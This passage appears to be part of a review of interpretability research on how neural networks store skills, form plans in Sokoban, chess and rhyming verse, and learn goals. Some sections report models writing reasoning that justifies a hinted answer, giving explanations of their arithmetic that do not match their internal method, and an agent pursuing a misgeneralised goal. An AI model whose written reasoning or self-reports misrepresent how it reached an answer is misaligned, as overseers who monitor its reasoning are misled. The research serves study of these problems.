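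The same distinction applies to fine-tuning. Suppose a developer takes the task vector for opposites and builds it into the model as a *bias*, a set of weights that a layer adds to its output on every input. The model would then give opposites without being shown examples, and comparing its weights before and after would show a small, localised change. But that change would contain only the signal that selects the procedure for finding opposites, while the procedure itself would still be stored in the same weights as before.

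Some grafts could work by making the model apply a skill it already has. Panigrahi and colleagues found that grafting only biases works poorly, so these grafts cannot be biases alone, but other weights can have the same effect. To test this, one can give the original model good examples in its prompt. If it then does as well as the fine-tuned model, fine-tuning probably changed when the model uses the skill more than whether it has it.

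This matters most when a developer wants to remove a skill. Subtracting a weight difference might delete the procedure, or it might only stop the usual prompts from triggering it. Both would lower the model's score, but in the second case an unusual prompt or a little more training could bring the skill back.

### Training a skill into a chosen place

Developers can choose where a network will store a skill before training it, instead of searching for the skill afterwards. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes one method. The developer labels some of the training data and assigns it to a region of the network. The network computes its output on labelled data as usual, but a mask blocks the resulting weight updates outside that region.

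For example, suppose a network outputs ux + vx, with both weights starting at 0, and is trained to output 4 when x is 1. Ordinary gradient descent changes u and v equally, so both end at 2, and deleting v only halves the output. If the developer lets this example change only v, training ends with u = 0 and v = 4. The network still outputs 4, but deleting v now removes the skill completely.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) introduced a variant called *selective gradient masking*. The original method blocked the signals that pass back through the activations in some layers. The new method blocks adjustments to the weights themselves and can do so in every layer. The new method did less harm to what the model was supposed to keep and let less of the unwanted material leak into other weights.

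The main test was to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. For the same loss of other knowledge, selective gradient masking removed more biology than either of two filters that left biology out of the training data. The weak filter drops only articles labelled as biology, so it misses what other articles say about the subject. The strict filter also drops articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, so the model loses a lot of knowledge that nobody wanted to remove.

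Masking also handled wrong labels better than filtering did, as did the earlier form of gradient routing. If a filter misses a biology article, the model learns from it like any other. With masking, unlabelled biology text still mostly changed the weights set aside for biology, even though its updates weren't restricted to them. This is plausibly because those weights already contribute most to the model's predictions on such text, so training keeps improving them.

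Before training starts, the developer has to know what she may want to remove, label enough of it, and set aside weights for it. Deleting those weights should then remove the stored knowledge itself, so that no prompt can retrieve it, unless the model can piece it together from what it learnt about medicine and chemistry.

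## Plans in game-playing networks

A network's weights can hold a skill indefinitely, but a plan suits only one situation, so the network has to form it while running. Much of the best evidence that networks do this comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

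### A network that learnt Sokoban without built-in search

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks on 900,000 Sokoban levels, each with four boxes on a ten-by-ten grid. At each step, a network received a picture of the level and chose a direction to move. It earned points for putting boxes on targets and finishing the level, and lost a little for each step. The researchers gave it neither the rules of the game nor search code like MuZero's.

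Their best design is both convolutional and recurrent. Its hidden state has three layers of 32 *channels*, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the level. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, and each pass is called a *tick*. The hidden state then carries over to the next move.

After a billion steps of training, this network solved 99% of new levels, while a rival with a built-in simulator of future moves solved 84%. Guez and colleagues then made the trained network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The picture didn't change, so the network got no new information about the level, but its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network did not improve. Guez and colleagues counted the improvement as a sign of planning, because an algorithm that refines a plan should benefit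 from extra rounds of computation.

Since a complicated set of habits could produce the same behaviour, other researchers looked inside the network.

### Reading the plan square by square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network of the same design. For each square, they tried to predict the direction, if any, from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction, if any, in which the agent would next push a box off it. Linear probes predicted both from the 32 activations that one layer holds for that square, and did far better than probes on the picture of the level. Adding the activations for neighbouring squares helped very little, so the network seems to store what will happen at a square in the activations for that square.

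These predictions, drawn on the board as arrows, form routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched the routes develop by decoding the predictions at successive ticks and steps. Several routes grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one level, the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it switched a box's route to a different target.

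Those are chosen examples, but Bush and colleagues also ran 1,000 episodes in which the agent had to stand still for the first five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The decoded plan matched the agent's later moves better as the ticks went by.

### Changing the plan

To test whether the network uses these representations, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, and tried to make the agent take the long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to the activations for squares on the short route, and a direction vector at the start of the long route. The routes were for the agent itself in some levels and for a box in others. An attempt succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

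For comparison, they repeated the experiment with vectors of similar size from untrained, random probes. The success rates are averages over five probes of each kind:

| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probes | Agent's route, random probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
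| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random results for the agent's route vary widely. At layer 3 their mean is 27.8% and their standard deviation is 37.9 points, which is possible only if at least one of the five random probes worked in more than two-thirds of the levels. Perhaps any strong disturbance on the short route can drive the agent off it, and these levels have only one other route. The box result at layer 3 has a lower success rate but is better evidence, because random vectors almost never produced it. Each set of 200 levels consisted of only 25 handmade designs, rotated and reflected.

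Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on standard difficult levels. Editing the planned direction of a box changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. The edits seemed to fail where the new push would have jammed the box. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without jamming the box. Edits to the agent's planned direction worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the more generous count.

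When the researchers stopped editing partway through a level, the network usually formed a better plan again and followed it. Changing a plan once may therefore have little lasting effect while the network can still compute the old one.

### Why extra thinking time helps

Taufeeque and colleagues also gave the network extra time by making it stand still for six steps. This raised its success rate by 4.7%, and levels with longer solutions benefited most. In the levels it solved only with the extra time, it had otherwise put the first box on a target about four steps too early. It had acted before finishing its plan, and in Sokoban it often could not undo the mistake.

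The trained agent sometimes makes time for itself. Near the start of a level it may walk in a circle without touching a box, although every step costs points. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that this pacing gives the network more ticks in which to improve its plan, and they checked this in several ways:

- They scored the decoded plan by a measure that combines how many of its predicted moves were right with how many of the real moves it included. At the start of a circle the plan scored 51%, compared with 68% at similar moments elsewhere. It then improved by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60.
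- Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles.
- When they retrained the network with a "wait" action that cost less than walking, the agent replaced much of its pacing with waiting.

Some circles are probably accidents, but most seem to serve the plan. Consistent with this, Bush and colleagues found that over the first 50 million training steps, the network began to benefit from extra time only once probes could decode its plans well.

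### How the network builds a route

A probe can find a combination of activations that predicts a move without showing how the network computes it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a simpler description by inspecting all 96 channels of the network from the 2024 study. Many channels represent a single direction. If a "box right" channel is highly active at a square, the agent will push a box on that square to the right. They classed 59 channels as *path channels*, which hold the plan. The other 37 mostly hold the next action, the positions of targets, or nothing the researchers could interpret.

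To check this division, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a group of channels had carried over from earlier computation and let the network recompute it from the picture. Doing this to the path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the rate by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the gap. Editing path channels directly also redirected the agent more reliably than editing along the probes' directions, especially for the agent's own moves (53.2% against 20.7%). Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes put some weight on channels that correlate with the plan but do not affect it.

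The procedure that builds the plan is in the network's *kernels*, the small grids of weights that each layer applies at every square. Consider this level:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | | | | |
| **B** | agent | box | | |
| **C** | | | wall | target |

The agent has to push the box right twice and then down, walking around it before the last push. The numbers below are invented, and the real network does all of this in parallel, with several channels for each direction.

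1. Some kernels respond to the picture and start routes at both ends. At B2, where the box is, they set "right" and "down" to 0.5 each. At B4 they set "down" to 0.5, because a box pushed down from there lands on the target.
2. Extension kernels lengthen the routes by one square, passing on half of each value. "Right" at B3 gets 0.25 from the box's route, which continues straight on. It gets another 0.25 from the target's route, which runs backwards round the corner from B4. The two routes have met, and "right" at B3 is 0.5.
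3. Pushing the box down would take it to C2, with the edge of the level below it and a wall to its right. Stopping signals from these obstacles make "down" at C2 negative, say −0.5.
4. Extension kernels now carry both results back to the box. "Right" at B2 gains half of 0.5 and rises to 0.75, while "down" gains half of −0.5 and falls to 0.25.
5. Other kernels make the directions at a square suppress each other, so that the winner takes all. "Right" becomes 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and "down" becomes 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 and drops out.

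This leaves "right" at B2, "right" at B3 and "down" at B4, which is the plan. (The kernels would also extend the target's route up to A4, but that branch does not connect to the box.) After each push, the new picture cancels the completed step, and the remaining steps stay in the hidden state.

The plan in this example is a few activations that exist only for this level. The kernels are weights, so they would stay the same if someone moved the wall, but they would build a different route.

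Taufeeque and colleagues tested the main steps separately. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active. To test how the network abandons a bad route, they made the negative values next to it positive. This stopped the route from fading in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold distant moves, but only 48.9% for channels that hold moves within about the next ten steps. They also found path channels, extension kernels and the winner-takes-all step in four more networks trained from different random starting points. Other parts of the network remain unexplained, including how it decides when to switch from one box to another.

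The researchers also used their understanding of the kernels to help the network solve larger levels. It had trained only on ten-by-ten levels, and on much larger ones its routes faded before reaching the target. The researchers multiplied the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2, and read the next move with a probe because the network's output layer accepts only one grid size. The largest zigzag level the network could solve grew from 15 to 25 squares across, and it also solved a 40-by-40 level that it had previously failed. The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40-by-40 level as 1.4, but its appendix reports success at 1.2 and shows a plan stuck in a loop at 1.4. This change to the weights strengthened every route the network formed, whereas an edit to activations targets one plan.

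### Does the network search?

Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-optimizer as a system that searches through options and scores them against an objective that it represents. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues thought, with low confidence, that the Sokoban network does not search in this way, because they could not find any representation of how good each competing plan was. *Path Channels* argues that the network is a mesa-optimizer, because the strength of a path channel works like a value. Targets raise this strength, obstacles lower it, and the winner-takes-all step uses it to choose between routes.

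But a strong route does not always score well on the training reward. In one experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly completed routes, one 13 squares long and one 7, each lacking two squares. The agent loses points for every extra step, yet the network chose the longer route. It normally chooses short routes because they take fewer ticks to complete, but here the short route had lost that advantage because both routes lacked the same number of squares.

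So the network compares alternatives, but partly by a race between them. A researcher could miss this by looking for a list of imagined futures with scores, which is what Garriga-Alonso once expected to find. He worked on all three studies that looked inside the Sokoban network, so they are not fully independent.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

In an earlier study, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found a plan that lasts for only one pass through a network. Leela Chess Zero, the chess program they studied, normally combines a network with tree search. They removed the search and studied the network alone, a 15-layer transformer that treats each square of the board as a token.

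In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate from h4. If the network chooses the knight move by looking ahead, its activations at h4 should affect that choice before any piece has moved there. The researchers tested this by activation patching on about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered the best move, then copied the activations for one square from the changed position into the original.

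At layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, leaving out the first move's destination and the square that had been changed, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, which would cut 50% to about 37%.

They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting one number in this head's attention pattern to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe predicted the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

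This is good evidence of a plan, because the later move can be read from the network in advance and disrupting that information changes the first move. But the puzzles were chosen to require look-ahead, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. The network had also trained on the results of tree searches by an earlier model, so it was partly learning to imitate planning. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports that the network looks up to seven moves ahead, though the distance varies a good deal with the position, and finds some evidence that it considers several lines.

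A network can also find the right plan but not follow it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's output layer to the activations of earlier layers to see which move each would have chosen. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer ranked the winning move first, but the final output did not. Look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. Probes could decode the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and the attention head from layer 12 still mattered. The late layers shifted towards safe moves, but 87.3% of the winning lines involved a sacrifice.

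Sandmann and colleagues then steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. They conclude that a learnt preference for safety had overridden the plan. The steering also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it did more than remove an override. It may have made the network favour bold moves in general, which helps in puzzles where such moves tend to be right. Even so, anyone who predicted the network's moves in these positions from its decoded look-ahead would have been wrong.

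### Would other networks plan like this?

These networks learnt games in which planning helps. Researchers use Sokoban as a benchmark because players who fail to think ahead do badly at it, and Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that look-ahead may be unusually useful in chess. The Sokoban network's design also makes planning easier. Its hidden state has the same layout as the level, and its kernels can extend a route by one square at a time, which is also how far a push moves a box. A language model has no such grid, and most of its training rewards it for predicting the next token, whether or not the text follows a plan.

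The evidence extends a little beyond one network design and one game. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a Sokoban network that is not recurrent and in a network trained on a simplified version of Pac-Man. Leela is a transformer, like nearly all current language models, but it takes in the whole board at once and its attention runs in both directions. These cases show that ordinary training can produce plans in a network's activations without anyone building in a planner. They provide little evidence about how often this happens in networks trained on text, and the Sokoban circuit is unlikely to reappear in them.

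Language models may also have less need for hidden plans, because a reasoning model can write out its working and read it back, whereas the Sokoban agent had to walk in circles to gain computing time. But reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding rewards a model for its final result, which makes its training more like the Sokoban agent's.

Plans would be harder to find in a language model than in a chess network, even if they were common. Jenner and colleagues correctly guessed that a chess network would store a future move at the square where the piece would land. A word that a language model has not yet written has no position of its own, so researchers first have to work out where the model might represent it.

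## Plans in language models

Rhyming verse makes it easier to know where to look for a plan. In a couplet, the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first. A researcher therefore knows in advance how that word should sound and can search the activations for it before the model starts the second line.

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether its model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes in advance. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have improvised the line and looked for a rhyme only at the last word, or it might have chosen "rabbit" first and written the line to end with it.

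Anthropic's researchers used a *cross-layer transcoder* with 30 million features. This is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that approximates a model's MLP layers. At the line break, before the model began the poem's second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model became much more likely to write lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they suppressed both words and injected a feature for "green" from another poem, the line's ending changed, but only if they intervened at the line break.

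In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting a word's feature made the model end the line with that word 70% of the time. But *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) points out that the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed some plans or the model does not always make one. The model and the transcoder are private, so outsiders have had to look for the same effect in other models.

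### Forward and backward planning

Two of these later studies, *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), divide planning into two parts. In *forward planning*, an early activation represents a later word, or a property of it such as its sound, and causes the model to write that word. In *backward planning*, the same representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the later word. In the line ending "like a starving rabbit", forward planning produces "rabbit" and backward planning produces "like a starving".

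Hanna and Ameisen call a representation a plan only if it helps to cause a later word (forward planning) and also shapes the words leading up to it. After "The capital of Texas", for example, a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the next word is "is" whatever the city, so the representation has not shaped the words before "Austin". Under a looser definition, a plan is any representation of future steps that helps to cause them, so forward planning is enough.

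Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test checks whether a model plans just past the next word. A model that reads "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant". It helps the model choose "an" rather than the more common "a" if it already represents the noun. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The two smallest always chose "a", and only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

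Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights, which often got the article wrong. Neither change had much effect when the noun took "a", probably because a model can get those cases right by defaulting to "a".

To test whether the "accountant" feature raises the score for "an" directly or through other features, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the experiment while holding all the other features fixed. The effects became much weaker, so the planned noun must act partly through other features, such as ones that promote "a" or "an".

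### The rhyme word and the line break

Ma and Rui used linear probes to look for the coming rhyme in three families of open models, Qwen3, Llama and Gemma-3. In the largest model of each family, the probes predicted the rhyme much better from the line break than from the words after it. The line break had no clear advantage in the smaller Qwen3 and Llama models. In Gemma-3 it had an advantage at every size, which grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest.

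They also tried activation patching on pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". A successful patch made the model rhyme with the other line's last word, as in "and hoped that someone would appear" after a line ending in "fright". The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they patched a single position in every layer at once.

| Model | Patching the rhyme word | Patching the line break |
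|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Patching one layer at a time showed that Gemma-3-27B, unlike the other models, comes to rely on the line break for the rhyme. In the early layers, the rhyme depended on the activation at the rhyme word. Around layer 30 this effect dropped sharply, and patching at the line break began to have the larger effect. That effect peaked at layer 33, where patching switched 63% of completions. The 95% interval is wide, from 48% to 78%, because the estimate comes from only five pairs of lines, with 20 completions for each. A steering experiment with ten rhymes and far more lines found the same pattern. Steering at the line break succeeded 85% to 95% of the time between layers 30 and 40.

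Ma and Rui then traced how information about the rhyme reaches the line break. They ran the model with only the activation at the rhyme word replaced, and saved the outputs of five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 at the line break. Next, they ran the original prompt, replacing only those five heads' outputs with the saved ones. The rhyme switched in 57% of completions, about 90% of the peak at layer 33. Replacing the outputs of random sets of heads had no effect.

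Patching the activation at the rhyme word gives weaker evidence of a plan. In the first few layers, that activation encodes little more than the word itself, so replacing it is much like editing the prompt. A model with no plan could still attend to the new word when it reached the end of the line it was writing, and rhyme with it. Ma and Rui therefore describe Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B as relying on the rhyme word throughout, and count only the line break in Gemma-3-27B as a place where a model holds a plan.

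Maar and colleagues made similar measurements in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They calculated the average difference in activations between lines with two different rhymes, such as "-ick" and "-ain", and added it at one token. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, but adding it at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The two studies agree about where interventions work, but only Maar and colleagues count the last word as a place where the model represents its planned rhyme. They conclude that such planning is universal in language models, even those with a billion weights.

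Size alone does not determine whether a model uses the line break. A Gemma model with nine billion weights does, while a Llama model with 70 billion does not. Tokenization does not explain the difference either. Qwen3 and Llama treat the comma and the line break as one token and Gemma-3 treats them as two, but Gemma-3-12B also treats them as two, and patching the line break had no effect there.

Even Gemma-3-27B does not strictly need the line break. When Maar and colleagues prevented later tokens from attending to it, the model still rhymed and planned well. It also did so when they blocked only the last word, and failed only when they blocked both. The model seems able to get the rhyme from either one.

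### Whether the words in between prepare for the rhyme

Changing the rhyme could change a line's last word even if the model doesn't plan ahead, so changes to the earlier words are better evidence of planning. Maar and colleagues found that the earlier words often changed too. When a prompt ended in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards the rhyme "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

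To measure this, they took second lines that a model had written, removed the first line and the final word, and asked the model to supply the final word again. Given only "And stood for years, enduring every", without the first line's "brick", a model should favor a rhyme for "brick" only if the remaining words make one likely. All 23 models produced the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering predicted the new rhyme about as strongly as ordinary lines predicted the original one.

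Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion with Qwen3. At the end of the first line, they weakened the features for one rhyme and strengthened those for another. With this steering, the 14-billion-weight model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%, which is good evidence of forward planning. They then tested whether the words it wrote under steering suited the new rhyme better than the words it wrote without steering. With steering on, the model produced the new rhyme equally often after either set of words, so they saw no strong backward planning.

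Differences in method explain much of this disagreement. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the model still had access to the first line, with its altered rhyme features, and could attend back to it for the rhyme whatever the intervening words were. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so any preference for the rhyme had to come from the second line. Their test should therefore detect smaller amounts of preparation. But a line can also pass their test because of a short phrase near its end. One steered completion ended in "sun and rain", and "sun and" makes "rain" likely by itself, so the model might have begun preparing only two words before the rhyme.

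Both studies' findings about the models' internals support this reading. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads read the rhyme from the end of the first line. Replacing their outputs with those from a steered run reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four examples. However, the heads usually affected the next word only towards the end of the second line. In the larger Qwen3 models, features that mark the approaching end of a line of verse become active partway through the second line. These features cause the model to attend to the first line and retrieve the sound it has to match. In a small minority of couplets, Qwen3-14B also activated a feature for a particular word slightly early, such as "night" before it wrote "in the night".

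Most of these open models therefore seem to start the second line with little preparation and adjust its last few words to fit the rhyme. Maar and colleagues call this planning, and Hanna and Ameisen call it local planning at most, but the two groups' evidence is compatible.

The open models' plans may also be less specific than those of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which Anthropic's researchers found features for particular words. Maar and colleagues tried to steer between "night" and "light", which rhyme, and could shift the choice by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. Steering between rhyme sounds worked much better, so these models may settle on a sound early and choose the word later.

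### Commitment just before the word

An earlier paper by Jacopin, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, at first seemed to replicate Anthropic's result in two much smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. He tried suppressing the features for one rhyme and injecting a feature for another at each token of the prompt, and this worked at only one position. He proposed that transformers commit to a decision in their early layers, that attention heads carry it forward, and that no later layer corrects it.

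In a note added in July 2026, Jacopin corrected the comparison with Claude. His prompts contained everything except the last word of the poem. The intervention worked at the final token, immediately before the rhyme, and had no effect at the line break. The model committed to the word before its last layers had run, but it was already about to write that word. This is evidence about how a model makes a single choice, but it is little evidence about whether a model plans a line.

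The correction also helps explain why Jacopin's results conflict with those of Maar and colleagues, whose steering vectors changed the rhyme in every model they tried. Jacopin's attempts with similar vectors failed, but he added them at the final token and required a particular word. Maar and colleagues changed the activation at the rhyme word and accepted any word with the right sound.

Jacopin studied the question again in September, using four models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights and six transcoders. The intervention again worked only at or next to the final token. Random features also had most of their effect there, though it was much weaker, so the location partly reflects where any added vector can most easily affect the next word.

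He then injected a word's feature at the line break and let the models write the whole last line. The word appeared at the start of the line instead of the end. In one set, 703 of 720 lines began with it, and the rhyme did not change.

Jacopin had chosen these features because they make a model output a word, so he could have missed features that represent a word for later use. He therefore replaced the entire residual stream at the line break, in every layer, with activations from a poem that had a different rhyme. The rhyme switched in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. This is strong evidence that these small models do not keep a usable plan at the line break, and it matches what Ma and Rui, and separately Maar and colleagues, found in models of similar size.

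### An agent finding its way across a grid

An agent that has to reach a destination needs a series of steps, rather than the one future word needed for a rhyme. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes an experiment with gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open models. The researchers gave the model text grids, 7 to 15 squares a side, showing walls, a goal and the agent's position. The model could see the whole grid, and it reasoned in writing and then chose one move at a time.

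The researchers recorded activations just before and just after the written reasoning, and used one probe to predict what was on each square. Before reasoning, it was right for about 70% to 75% of squares, although a linear probe was right for only 39% on grids 11 squares wide. The more flexible probe may have computed some of this information itself instead of reading it from the activations, but it placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions on average, even on the largest grids. It was less precise about walls.

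On average, 58% of the agent's wrong moves on the real grid would have been right on the decoded grid, so the agent may have been heading for the goal with a poor idea of where things were. This percentage needs some caution because there are only four possible moves, so some matches would occur by chance, and because the agent's moves overall fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one.

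Some detours had causes other than misperceiving the grid. In one version, the grid contained a key that opened nothing, and the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. When two routes were equally short and one passed a key, the agent collected the key 67% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model had learnt to associate keys with progress in games, and that its instructions did not fully suppress the association.

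A second probe had to predict the agent's next ten moves. It produced all ten at once, so that it could not use its first guesses to work out the rest. The results depended on whether the model had already reasoned:

| What the probe predicted | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the squares | about 75% | about 60% |
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |

The probe was also better at predicting the next two, three or four moves in order when it used activations from after reasoning. For longer sequences it did better with activations from before reasoning, but its success rates were low: it got the first five moves right 7.3% of the time and the first seven 3.8%.

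Routes across a grid often run straight, so a probe that predicted five moves in the same direction would sometimes be right without reading any plan. This makes random guessing, which would get all five moves right only 0.1% of the time, an easy baseline to beat.

The researchers think that reasoning shifts the activations away from describing the surroundings and towards choosing the next move. Another possibility is that, once the model has written out a route, it can look up the later moves in that text and has less need to represent them in its activations at the tokens the probe reads.

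The experiment does not show that the agent uses the moves that the probes decoded. Patching a single layer at the tokens where the probes worked did not change what the agent did. Patching succeeded only when it covered all the layers together, either at the tokens that describe the grid or just before the agent named its move. Changing every layer at the grid tokens is close to showing the agent a different grid, so it reveals little about a plan. The decoded moves may still be a plan, but the evidence is weaker than for the routes in the Sokoban network, where editing the route changed what the agent did.

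### Plans written out as reasoning

Researchers can test a written plan the same way as a hidden one, by changing it and watching what the model does. When Liu and colleagues removed or repeated the plans in coding agents' instructions, the agents' success rates changed, so the text affected their work.

A model's own reasoning is harder to assess because the model may have reached its answer before writing the steps. Suppose it writes "17 × 6 = 102, and 102 + 5 = 107". A researcher can change the first 102 to 112 and let the model continue from there. If it answers 117, it has used the written step. If it answers 107, it may have computed the answer beforehand, or it may have corrected the error.

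Maar and colleagues asked Gemma-3-27B how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost, and began its answer with "Now there". The model normally continues "are 3". When they steered the activation at the question mark towards the answer 1, it wrote "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When they typed "is" themselves, without steering, it never wrote "1", so the change of verb alone did not explain the change of number. Something earlier in the activations had influenced both words.

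This example shows that the words leading up to an answer can agree with it without causing it, but it was a favourable example. Across all test questions whose answer was 3, steering changed the verb only about 9% of the time.

Maar and colleagues also see forward and backward planning over a whole page of reasoning. They cite earlier experiments in which researchers pushed models towards a wrong answer, for instance by hinting at it, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified that answer. Maar and colleagues argue that the model must have been considering the suggested answer before it wrote the steps. But the hint usually stays in the prompt, so the model can read it at every step, just as it can look back at a rhyme word. The behaviour shows that the written steps did not produce the answer independently, but not that the model stored a plan in its activations.

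Explanations that a model writes after answering are even less reliable. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding the ones and carrying the 1, but its features showed a different method. One group computed the approximate sum, another computed the last digit, 5, from the last digits 6 and 9, and the model combined the two results.

Written steps are most likely to cause the answer when a problem needs more dependent steps than the network can do in a single pass. The model then has to put intermediate results somewhere it can reuse them, and its written reasoning is the obvious place. On an easy question, it can find the answer without writing out the steps, so the reasoning may only justify an answer it had already found. The same model can do both, which matters to anyone who hopes to monitor it by reading its reasoning.

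There is some direct evidence that written reasoning helps a model reach its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* found that some activations computed during written reasoning still help when researchers patch them into another run. In the grid experiment, the next move became much easier to decode after the model had reasoned, as one would expect if the reasoning helped to decide the move. Neither result shows that the model followed the particular steps it wrote.

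### How far ahead hidden plans reach

The longest hidden plan confirmed by interventions covers about one line of verse. "Rabbit" is the seventh word of its line, and in Ma and Rui's couplets the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break on average. The evidence at this distance is strongest for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B. In Haiku, changing the planned word changed both the ending and the words leading up to it. Most of the other models show clear preparation only a few words ahead.

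Other researchers have decoded, from a model's internal representations, the topic of a paragraph it had not yet written or properties of its whole response. These would be much longer plans if the model used them. But Hanna and Ameisen point out that when a model is counting 0, 2, 4, 6, one can predict its text far ahead even though counting needs no plan. Until someone shows that changing such a representation changes the text to match, a long-range prediction may reflect only that some kinds of text are predictable.

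All of these models are also small or old compared with the most capable models of 2026, so failing to find long plans in them is weak evidence that newer models lack them. Hanna and Ameisen suggest why training might matter as well as size. In pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" still receives the correct "an" from the training text before predicting the noun, so failing to plan does little harm to its later predictions. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistake, as the Sokoban network did.

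Maar and colleagues found weak evidence of such an effect. Models trained to follow instructions scored higher on the planning measures than the same models did before that training. But the trained models also rhymed better, which may explain the difference, since planning scores rise with rhyming ability. A clearer test would measure a model's planning before and after reinforcement learning, using a task it performs equally well both times.

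## Goals in game-playing agents

Every Sokoban level has the same goal, to get the boxes onto the targets, so editing the network's plans could not show where it stores that goal. An agent that has learnt the wrong goal is easier to study, because the goal it learnt and the intended one can lead it to different places.

### An agent that heads for the wrong place

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. The mouse earned a reward only when it reached the cheese, which in training was always in the top right corner. When the researchers later put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

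Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*: in situations unlike its training, an agent keeps its abilities but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. The reward was correct, since it always depended on reaching the cheese. But in every training maze, reaching the top right corner earned the same reward as reaching the cheese, just as "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward during training in Hubinger and colleagues' example. Langosco and colleagues add that goal misgeneralisation can happen in a network that does no internal search, so it is not evidence of a mesa-optimizer.

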